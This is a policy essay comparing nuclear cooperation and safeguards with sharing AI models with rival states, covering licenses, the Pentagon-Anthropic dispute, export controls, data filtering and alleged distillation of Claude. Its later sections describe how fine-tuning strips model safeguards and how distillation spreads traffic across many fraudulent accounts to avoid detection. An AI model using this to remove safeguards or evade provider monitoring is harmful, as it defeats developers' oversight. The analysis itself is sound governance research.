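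This reading was more plausible then than it sounds now. The United States and the Soviet Union had both tried using nuclear explosions for excavation, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 promised its members a share of any benefits from such explosions. In *India's Nuclear Test* (Deyoung and Kapur), Ashok Kapur, replying to a critic, listed "peaceful" explosives technology separately from nuclear weapons. But a device built for excavation could also be used as a weapon, so the NPT barred members without nuclear weapons from making any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose. India, which had not joined the treaty, could argue that its test complied with the wording of its pledge, even though its suppliers had understood the pledge to forbid such a test.

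Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days of India's 1974 nuclear test and ended it in 1976. This slowed India's civilian power program, because Indian engineers had to finish a Canadian-designed power station alone. It affected the weapons program much less, because the CIRUS reactor ran on natural uranium, which India could supply itself, and the heavy water was already in the country. India could keep running CIRUS without Canada, much as someone with a copy of a model's weights can keep using the model after the developer cuts off hosted access.

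The penalty was also temporary. In July 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to reopen civilian nuclear trade with India, which still had its weapons and had not joined the NPT. Fuhrmann's *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* attributes this to Washington's wish for a partner against a rising China. A country that expects to become strategically useful therefore has reason to take a threat of permanent exclusion less seriously.

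Without CIRUS, India would probably still have built a bomb, but later. India later spent ten years building a larger reactor, Dhruva, which started up in 1985. If it had begun a similar reactor in 1964, the year of China's first nuclear test, and taken the same ten years, it would have had its first plutonium around 1975 and could have tested a device soon after. However, Dhruva was an enlarged CIRUS, and its builders had decades of Indian experience. A first attempt without that design or experience might have taken many years longer. The reactor's date alone wouldn't have determined when India tested a device, since India waited years to test one after it could extract plutonium.

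### Evidence from many countries

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) statistically analyzed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to start nuclear weapons programs and to build a bomb, especially when they also faced security threats. This held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, and Fuhrmann concluded that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

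The main difficulty is selection, because countries that want a bomb have more reason to seek help. Suppose 10 of 100 countries want one, and half of those will start a weapons program whether or not anyone helps them. Eight of the 10 seek and receive civilian nuclear help, as do 36 of the other 90. Four of the 44 countries with help then start a program, or 9 percent, compared with 1 of the 56 without it, or 2 percent. Help would seem to make a weapons program five times as likely, though in this example it has no effect.

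Fuhrmann's own thesis shows that the problem is real, because it found that countries already pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely than others to receive nuclear technology. Suppliers also favored allies and countries that shared an enemy with them, and a country with a dangerous enemy has its own reasons to want a bomb. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found very little evidence that concern about proliferation guided these choices. In *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), four critics responded to Fuhrmann's article on weapons programs.

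Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical cooperation program, the most widely available source of nuclear help. They found a link between weapons programs and aid with the fuel cycle, the steps that prepare nuclear fuel and deal with it after use. One would expect this aid to matter most, since the same steps can produce bomb material. But governments choose which projects to request, and one considering a bomb would presumably request fuel-cycle projects, so the link could reflect what governments already wanted as much as what they learned from the aid.

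Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, looked only at countries with a power reactor in operation or under construction. Twenty-eight of them never pursued nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009. For his main test, he used 6,198 country-years, each covering one country in one year, from 1954 to 2000. He also compared how often weapons programs succeeded, how well American intelligence judged them, and how often the United States imposed sanctions:

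| Outcome | With an energy program | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Started a weapons program in a given year | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Acquired weapons after pursuing them | 4 of 9 countries | 3 of 8 countries |
| American intelligence underestimated the weapons program | 14.8% of assessments | 51.5% of assessments |
| Faced American sanctions in a given year of pursuit | 29% | 8.9% |

Over 30 years, the rates in the first row would give a country a 14 percent chance of starting a weapons program with nuclear energy and a 6 percent chance without it. But richer, more industrial countries are more likely to have reactors and better able to attempt a bomb. When Miller accounted for wealth and industry, the odds of starting a weapons program were only 1.4 times as high with an energy program, a difference well within the range of chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by more than 7. He ran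 nine versions of the test and found no statistically clear effect of energy programs in any of them.

These results rest on only four new weapons programs, a rate of 0.51 percent in 780 country-years. One was Iran's, which began while the country's reactor project was dormant, and leaving Iran out noticeably weakens even the raw association. With so little data, Miller's tests could easily miss a moderate effect, but they are better evidence against a very large one.

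Selection could bias the results here too, but in the opposite direction. Nuclear energy would look safer than it is if suppliers refused reactors to the most dangerous buyers, or if countries that built reactors wanted weapons less than others did. Miller replies that suppliers rarely blocked reactors and that his models control for rivalries, recent disputes and nuclear-armed allies, but he accepts that he can't rule out hidden differences in motive.

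The two bodies of work conflict less than they seem to, because many of the agreements Fuhrmann counted never led to a power station. More than 20 countries in his data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a reactor. A country can get trained scientists from an agreement that leaves foreign governments little to watch or cut off, whereas a power station is conspicuous and usually needs a steady supply of foreign fuel. The comparison gives some support to the view that know-how is riskier to share than a service the recipient must keep buying. Hymans (2011) disputes that even know-how is dangerous, arguing that civil nuclear cooperation can hamper a developing country's capacity to build weapons.

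Miller's explanation is that an energy program makes a bomb technically easier but politically harder to build. Foreign intelligence agencies watch reactors and the companies that supply them. Their assessments were only slightly more accurate for countries with energy programs, at 37 percent, than for countries without them, at 33 percent. Agencies underestimated countries with energy programs less often, mostly because they overestimated them more often. A giver that watched a rival's use of shared AI just as suspiciously might catch more violations, but it would also make more false accusations, each of which could end a working arrangement.

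### What suppliers changed after 1974

India's test led the main exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed to require buyers to accept safeguards on what they bought and commit to peaceful use. Suppliers also closed the gap that India had used by no longer relying on the word "peaceful" and requiring recipients not to use anything they bought in any nuclear explosive.

In 1978 the United States went further and required most buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear plants, including those they had built themselves or bought elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) pointed out that this law barred civilian nuclear trade with India, so Bush needed Congress to change it. The suppliers' group adopted a similar rule in 1992. The broader requirement matters because a country can use an imported reactor only for civilian purposes while it makes plutonium for weapons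 in another one. Similarly, if an AI agreement covered only the shared model, a country could use the know-how it gained from that model to build military systems the agreement didn't cover.

Suppliers also restricted technology for the two processes that produce bomb material. Enrichment concentrates the useful part of uranium, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. In the 1970s the United States worked to stop or restrict sales of this technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Miller judges that it succeeded at least partly in every case. Pakistan still got the bomb, with the help of centrifuge designs that the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had taken from his job in the Netherlands. The supplier rules were much better at stopping equipment than know-how.

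Fuel gave suppliers more lasting leverage. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, and when Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programs but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Sweden had started its energy program partly to make plutonium for weapons. By 1963 its officials had found that reactors using enriched uranium made more financial sense, and the United States kept the price of that fuel low to encourage such choices. Sweden's civilian nuclear industry came to depend on American fuel, and a weapons program would have crippled that industry. In Taiwan, most officials at a 1977 meeting thought they had to accept American demands, because nuclear plants would soon supply half the island's electricity and the United States controlled their fuel.

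These examples are encouraging for hosted access, because a provider can also withhold it. But Taiwan and South Korea also relied on the United States for their defense, and a rival has no such protection to lose. Miller calls the two countries easy cases for his argument. The United States imposed sanctions on Pakistan and India in the late 1970s but waived them when it had other priorities.

The rules also depended on every important supplier following them. Before China joined the NPT in 1992, it gave Pakistan enough highly enriched uranium for a few bombs. Even so, the Belfer Center (2025) describes decades of mostly successful efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons, although it warns that several trends now threaten to reverse this success. Those efforts also included alliances and threats, so safeguards can explain only part of the success.

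### What uranium has that weights lack

Nuclear safeguards work largely because a bomb needs a rare material that is hard to make. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a country that wants it needs a reactor and a reprocessing plant, which are large, specialized buildings that inspectors can visit and satellites can photograph. But a military can run a shared AI model on the same kind of chips a bank uses, in a building that looks much like any other data center.

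Inspectors can also check whether uranium is missing. The Stanton Foundation describes mass balance checks, which compare what goes into a plant with what comes out, as routine at enrichment plants. If 100 tons of uranium go in and inspectors find only 99 tons in the product, the waste and the pipes, they know that one ton is unaccounted for. Measurement errors can hide a small theft, but a large one leaves a shortfall. Copying a model's weights leaves no shortfall, because the original is still there. An inspector could confirm that the licensed copy was running in a hospital without finding out whether an army base had a second copy.

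Counting uranium also gives other governments some time to respond, because a government that diverts it still has to turn it into a weapon. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, still doubts that the safeguards system could react quickly enough, and finds no consensus on how to treat countries that may have broken the rules. A government that has a model's weights could begin using them for military purposes such as translation with almost no warning.

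Know-how is even harder to track, and nuclear history offers little help. Safeguards could have tracked CIRUS's fuel, had anyone applied them, but not what Indian engineers learned from running the reactor and later used at Dhruva. The closest nuclear parallel to AI may be the gas centrifuge, which spins to enrich uranium. Miller cites research showing that a country with modest technical skills could build and run centrifuges without a reactor and with almost no outward sign. Most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected.

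Iraq shows how easily inspectors and spies can watch the wrong route to a bomb. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency found no identifiable nuclear weapons program there and judged that Iraq's chances of building a bomb by the 1990s depended critically on another country supplying a large reactor. Iraq turned to uranium enrichment instead, largely in secret, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War led to the end of its program.

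## Legal limits on military use

After India's 1974 nuclear test, suppliers replaced a vague promise of peaceful use with stricter terms. AI developers have used explicit terms from the start. Meta and DeepSeek have both published models under licenses that forbid military use, and the PLA has shown interest in models from both. A written rule restrains a state only if somebody can discover a breach and penalize it, and a developer that has published its weights can rarely do either.

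### Open licenses

Anyone who downloads Llama has to accept Meta's license. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires users to "adhere to the Acceptable Use Policy", a separate list of forbidden uses. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* lists "Military, warfare" first among the activities it forbids because they risk death or injury. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* keeps that ban and also forbids users from removing the model's safety measures.

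Researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC violated the policy when they tested Llama 2 on jamming enemy radar, as did the team behind ChatBIT when it used the first Llama. Meta said that any PLA use of its models was unauthorized, but both teams already had the files, and Meta could not disable them. Meta could have sued, but a Chinese court seems unlikely to rule against a PLA academy in favor of an American company.

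Meta later relaxed the ban for the US government. TechRadar reported that Meta had offered Llama to American agencies and contractors for national security work. Lockheed Martin used it to help write code, and Oracle used it to combine aircraft maintenance documents. The ban had probably hindered the American side more than the PLA, because American contractors who respected the license had needed Meta's permission, while Chinese military researchers had used Llama without it.

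DeepSeek's terms depend on the version. In a set of answers about its licenses, DeepSeek explained that it used the MIT license, a short standard license with almost no conditions, for code, and a license of its own for models. Legaltech News (2025) summarized the restrictions in that second license as including "any military use". DeepSeek also required anyone who released a modified version to pass on at least the same restrictions. But it released the R1 model under the MIT license, which allows people to use the model "without restriction". (Legaltech News attached the military ban to R1, but DeepSeek marks R1 as MIT-licensed on its own download page.)

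| Model | Released | License | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Meta's own | Forbidden |
| DeepSeek V2 | May 2024 | DeepSeek's own | Forbidden |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | DeepSeek's own | Forbidden |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | MIT | No limit |
| DeepSeek-70B, built on Llama | January 2025 | MIT, on top of Meta's | Forbidden by Meta |
| DeepSeek V3, updated | March 2025 | MIT | No limit |
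| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Meta's own | Forbidden |

A PLA unit that asked for DeepSeek in 2025 might therefore have been breaking the license, depending on which files its supplier installed. The distinction doesn't seem to have mattered to anyone. When specialists at the PLA's artillery academy compared R1 with V3, they discussed size and quality of reasoning. They preferred V3, which they had no right to use if they meant the original version. DeepSeek could hardly have sued them, since it depends on the Chinese government's goodwill.

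If the 70-billion-weight model that a PLA laboratory wanted to run on Nvidia chips was DeepSeek's version of Llama, Meta's military ban still applied to it. Meta's license also requires the name of any model built on Llama to start with "Llama", but the full name of DeepSeek's version starts with "DeepSeek". The naming rule is minor, but a well-known civilian company didn't follow it even though anyone can check a name. This suggests that a secretive army is unlikely to follow the military ban, since nobody can check whether it complies.

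### Terms of service

A company that sells hosted access can at least refuse customers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and in September 2025 it extended the exclusion to Chinese-controlled companies wherever they operate, including any that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in China. Anthropic reasoned that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

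This rule is easier to apply than a ban on military use because Anthropic has to find out who owns a customer and doesn't have to judge how the customer uses the answers. Company registers and payment records help identify owners, but customers can lie about who they are, as the state-sponsored group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did.

Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese organizations is a refusal to supply, so it is weak evidence about how well conditional sharing would work. If the two governments agreed that Chinese hospitals could use Claude, Anthropic would have to open the accounts and then distinguish hospital use from military use, a harder task that its current rule avoids. It would also lose a warning sign, because any traffic it traces to a Chinese organization is now suspect, but most of that traffic would be legitimate under the agreement.

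### Export licenses for the H200

An exporter who lies to the American government to get an export license commits a crime. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, which is more powerful than the H100, to approved customers in China. The Commerce Department set the conditions in January 2026 and said it would consider applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

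Under those conditions, the exporter must certify that American customers won't face a shortage, and shipments to China can't exceed half the volume sold in the United States. The buyer must have security procedures, keep the chips away from military uses, and screen customers who rent them remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips before export.

The laboratory confirms what the chips can do, but to learn how they are used in China, American officials start with what the exporter and the buyer tell them. Officials need the cooperation of China's Ministry of Commerce to visit a Chinese data center, so the government whose army would gain from diversion influences what inspectors can see. Under a 2022 policy, American officials can restrict exports to a company if its government keeps blocking inspections.

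The small number of chips needed for some military work also makes cheating easier. If Nvidia sold 600,000 H200s in the United States, it could sell up to 300,000 to China. The PLA laboratory that advertised for chips in 2025 wanted 16 H100s. Diverting 16 chips out of 300,000 would take only one in every 18,750. The license conditions are much more likely to prevent a large military data center, because diverting the thousands of chips it would need would leave a gap in some buyer's accounts.

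### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented case of a state rejecting a developer's limits comes from the United States. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision.

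Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition. Once it had delivered a model, it couldn't read the military's questions, change the model or shut it down. The software scored questions for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could go to court, but otherwise its position was much like that of a company that has given its weights to a foreign government.

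In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all restrictions on the military's use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two prohibitions, which concerned autonomous killing and surveillance. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill autonomously and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

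On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential to national security.

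Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. In March the government formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, which is why two courts could reach opposite results.

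In late March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the government-wide ban. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the second law. According to MeriTalk, these rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to keep working with other agencies. On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On September 25 the appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design".

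The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. When it became clear that Anthropic couldn't, government lawyers argued that it might tamper with the next version. Lin was unpersuaded, partly because the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. But a supplier does keep some influence after delivery, because it decides what the next model will be like and whether the customer gets it.

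The Pentagon has stopped using Claude. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of BBC reporting, says that the Pentagon missed its end-of-August target because Claude was built into several systems, and that it turned to Google, xAI and OpenAI. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had no operational impact, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). Palantir runs the Maven system, which had used Claude, so Sankar had reason to describe the change as painless, but the missed deadline suggests that it took some effort.

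On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Vincent (2026), in DefenseScoop, reported that 17 former national security officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that fell out of favor. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case because the court had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

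### What a foreign supplier can learn from it

The Pentagon, which had other suppliers, refused two narrow limits from an American company, even though the company couldn't enforce them. A rival's military would presumably be at least as reluctant to accept limits from a foreign company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the Pentagon by arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. A Chinese general could make the same argument against relying on an American model.

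The "all lawful uses" clause the Pentagon wanted would also mean something different abroad. In the United States, Congress and the courts can limit what counts as a lawful use, at least in principle. If an American company licensed a model to the Chinese government on the same terms, the Chinese government would decide what was lawful and could change the law whenever it liked.

Anthropic sued over the ban, using constitutional protections for speech and due process, and won an injunction within a month and a full ruling within six months. An American company that found the PLA breaking its terms would be unlikely to get similar relief from a Chinese court, but it would have less to fear from the Chinese government than Anthropic had from the US government. The Pentagon could threaten to compel Anthropic to work for it and to cut it off from thousands of American customers. China could do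 neither to a company with no business there, though it could do a great deal of harm to one with factories or large sales in the country.

The dispute is poor evidence that states secretly break the limits they have accepted, because the two sides were bargaining over what a contract should allow. *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, the March decision, noted that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed the Pentagon could drop Claude and find a vendor with looser terms. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in one operation, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

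The Pentagon spent months trying to get the two prohibitions removed, which could even be a point in favor of written limits. Officials who planned to ignore the prohibitions could have signed the contract and done as they pleased, since Anthropic couldn't see what they asked Claude to do. They may have expected their own lawyers and contractors to obey the contract, or feared that a breach would leak. Or they may have objected to a company having any say, as Hegseth's complaint about "veto power" suggests. The first two explanations depend on courts, a free press and contractors who can refuse an order, all of which are weaker in China.

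### Models as strategic goods

While the courts were hearing the case, the government was seeking Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, a program for using the model in defensive cybersecurity, and briefed senior officials before giving anyone outside the company access. News reports cited in Lin's ruling said that the White House budget office was preparing procedures for agencies to use Mythos, and that the NSA had begun to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had just declared Anthropic a risk. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by June agencies were clamoring for the model and the White House had given them no guidance.

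Among allies, Britain got access to Mythos early enough for its AI Security Institute to test the model that spring, while China got no access. Governments distribute advanced weapons in a similar order, to their own forces first, then to close allies, and never to rivals. But a company chose many of the recipients of Mythos, and an ally that gets access this way has no treaty or license to rely on if the company withdraws it, whether by choice or under pressure from Washington.

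China has begun to write formal rules, proposing on October 16, 2026 to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of controlled exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposal would prohibit the export of 14 outright and restrict the other 26. The prohibited group includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defense. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country. One would expect officials to say this, though China does revise the list from time to time.

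China's draft controls on AI exports have broad exemptions. They cover deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) notes that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft appeared.

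Chinese officials thus draw the line between handing over technology and letting foreigners use it as a service, which is also where the giver's control changes most. The draft is meant to protect Chinese secrets, however, and would not stop the PLA from using what China receives. It could also complicate an exchange such as a joint laboratory, where the Chinese engineers might need Beijing's permission to contribute their methods and the Americans could end up teaching more than they learned.

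### Raising the price of diversion

Supporters of legal limits can accept most of this and still argue that limits deter contractors. An army rarely does all its own AI work, and the companies it hires may have more to lose than it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese software company would make a profit of $8 million by adapting a shared model for the PLA. The company sees a 20 percent chance that the work would be discovered, in which case American sanctions would cost it $60 million in foreign business. Its expected loss is $12 million, so it would refuse the job unless the PLA paid at least $4 million more.

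The PLA could pay the higher price or hire a company that has no foreign business to lose. Either way, the rule works like a tax that falls most heavily on large international companies, which probably include some of the most capable, and least on small domestic contractors.

Anthropic's experience suggests how much companies fear this kind of penalty. The company told the court that if the ban returned, its revenue from defense contractors and related clients would fall by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Federal agencies began dropping Claude within hours of Trump's order. A government's own courts are probably less likely to stop it from blacklisting a foreign company, since foreign companies generally have fewer constitutional protections.

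A written limit also makes it easier for a supplier to cut off a rival. If the contract doesn't restrict military use, a supplier that closes the rival's account over a suspicious project is itself breaking the agreement. If it does, the supplier can cite a breach, which helps it persuade allied suppliers not to take over the business. A cutoff matters only if the recipient would have trouble replacing the service. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about eight months because three other companies were ready to supply alternatives, and the PLA already has several Chinese models it could use instead.

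The effect of a legal limit depends on its wording. Under a ban on "any military use", an army hospital that reads chest scans with the model is in breach, but a civilian ministry that translates intercepted messages may not be. A supplier could instead exclude specific users, such as PLA units and any company working for them under contract. The supplier then wouldn't need to judge the purpose of each request, and a public tender asking for the model would be evidence of a breach. However, PLA units name DeepSeek in their tenders because they risk nothing by doing so. If they could lose access to an American model by naming it, they would probably leave the name out.

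## Technical limits and inspection

An army can hide a breach of contract by leaving an American model's name out of its tenders, but it can't get military work out of a model that is unable to do it. Developers have tried to limit what their models can do, mainly to stop criminals and terrorists from misusing them. Their results show roughly what a government could expect if it shared a model with a rival. Where such limits fail, the government sharing the model has to find out how the recipient uses it, either by monitoring traffic on its own computers or by inspecting the recipient's.

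### Safeguards inside the weights

Developers usually add safeguards near the end of training by teaching a model to refuse certain requests, but the model keeps the underlying ability. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reviewed recent research for *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* and concluded that a small amount of further training can often undo these safeguards. They work for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, which develops the GLM models. Z.AI publishes model weights, so it has little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

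According to Tse and colleagues, fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards unintentionally. A hospital that fine-tuned a shared model on its own records might end up with one that no longer refused military requests, so an inspector couldn't treat the missing safeguard as proof of bad faith. Developers also publish separate filters that screen questions and answers, but these help only while the recipient keeps them running.

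Two newer ideas would leave the giver with more control. Researchers have trained small models that keep selected abilities in separate parts, which a developer could hold back when it releases the rest. Others propose encrypting the weights so that the model runs only after an authorized decryption step, which would let the giver cut off access almost as it can with a hosted model. Tse and colleagues report that nobody has yet demonstrated either idea on a frontier model. A rival that wanted the weights to avoid a foreign cutoff would presumably refuse the encrypted version.

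### Keeping the model ignorant

A more durable approach is to keep the model from learning something in the first place. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch and removed documents related to hazardous biology from the training text of some. A simple program flagged documents containing suspicious terms. In one version, a small model then read some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of all documents. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training, and the filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tests.

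O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the material that had been filtered out of their training data. The filtered models resisted through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments), more than ten times what models with safeguards added later could withstand.

The improvement is large, but the original training used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the filtered models resisted. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the amount resisted isn't very large in absolute terms. Their models were also small, and they tested a single hazard, mostly with multiple-choice questions. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) estimates that the original developer could put missing material back fairly efficiently, while an adversary would find it quite expensive. A state with its own frontier labs is more like the developer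 than like the adversary most researchers have in mind.

Other reviews from 2026 also present filtering as promising but difficult. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes changes to training data as an effective way to limit dual-use knowledge, but notes that experiments are expensive, prone to error and slow to give results. A developer that filters badly may have to retrain the model.

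Ordinary military tasks are much harder to exclude by filtering training data than a narrow hazard is. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but not on general tendencies. A model learns to translate an intercepted message from the same text that teaches it to translate a novel, so a developer can't filter out one ability and keep the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviors. For cyber operations, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also limiting defensive security, because the two abilities are closely intertwined.

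A giver could still remove text about weapons, tactics and military units from the training data, but this would probably achieve little. Military users often supply the relevant text themselves, such as a captured document or a maintenance log, and a filtered model can still process it. Armed forces also have more military text than any AI developer could delete. ChatBIT's makers, for example, started from a model trained on little such text. Filtering is worth doing for a shared model that might otherwise help someone make a biological weapon, but it wouldn't limit the model to civilian use.

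### Controls on hosted access

Identity checks, monitoring and cutoffs work only while the developer controls the connection between the user and the model, as Tse and colleagues point out.

Identity checks would be easier under an agreement between governments than in an open market, because the recipient could supply a list of approved hospitals and the provider could refuse everyone else. But the recipient's government would write the list, and a provider can't easily tell whether the person using a hospital's account is a doctor. The provider can also use monitoring software to score each request for risk and look for patterns across thousands of accounts, although the code summaries that trained a PLA unit's local model would have looked harmless individually.

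O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining filtering with hosted access. A provider could offer everyone a model that lacks sensitive knowledge and let only trusted users consult a separate store of that knowledge. The store would stay on the provider's computers, so a rival's hospitals could use the model without access to the store. Like filtering, and for the same reason, this would work for facts but not for skills such as translation or programming.

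A provider can cut off access quickly, but it can't always limit the cutoff to the intended users. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because officials feared that military intelligence users in China and other countries of concern might use them. Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that Anthropic responded by disabling the models globally. Customers with no connection to China lost access too. A provider will be more reluctant to cut off a rival if doing so also cuts off allies and paying customers, and the rival may expect that reluctance.

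### The allegation against Alibaba

Even a perfect cutoff can't recover answers a customer has already collected. In a June 10, 2026 letter to two senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, of distilling Claude on a larger scale than anyone it had caught before. Freifeld reports that Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, the exchanges targeted software engineering and the reasoning AI agents need, both of which have obvious military uses.

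These figures work out to about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account. A programmer could easily send that many, so a provider that looked at accounts separately would see 25,000 fairly ordinary customers. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of together generating over 16 million exchanges. It said it looks for massive volume, repetitive structure and a narrow focus on skills that are valuable for training. It had traced some accounts to particular labs through technical records attached to the requests.

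The same signs would be less useful under a sharing agreement. If 20,000 hospitals each asked a model to summarize 32 patient records a day, they would also generate 640,000 similar exchanges on one narrow task. The provider would have to distinguish a national health service from a distillation campaign by judging how useful the answers would be for training another model. It could ban software engineering requests from hospital accounts, but that would also block legitimate requests from hospital programmers. Anthropic says it is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for ordinary customers. If that works, a distillation campaign would gain less even when the provider mistakes it for an ordinary customer.

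Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a widely used technique and attributed the charge to anxiety about losing technological dominance.

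The Chinese government answered a similar charge a month later, after American officials threatened sanctions over the alleged distillation behind Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), the Chinese ministry's spokesperson said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to depend on copying them.

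Anthropic said in February that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A lab could therefore start learning from a new model almost at once, which weakens the point about timing. But outsiders can't check the account records behind this claim or the one about Alibaba, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much Qwen's models improved. The allegation is fairly good evidence that somebody extracted answers on a very large scale, but much weaker evidence of how much they gained from it.

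Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told Fortune (2026) that questioning a model over a network "is not exporting the model", so American export controls don't cover distillation. Congress could change the law, but a new law would still depend on the provider noticing the campaign, which in this case lasted 45 days by Anthropic's count.

### Why some technologies resist inspection

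If technical limits can't restrict a shared model to civilian use, the giver might try to verify that the recipient is keeping its promise. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers a theory of when verification can work for technologies with both military and civilian uses. An agreement has to produce enough information to reveal cheating, but collecting that information can expose secrets unrelated to the agreement.

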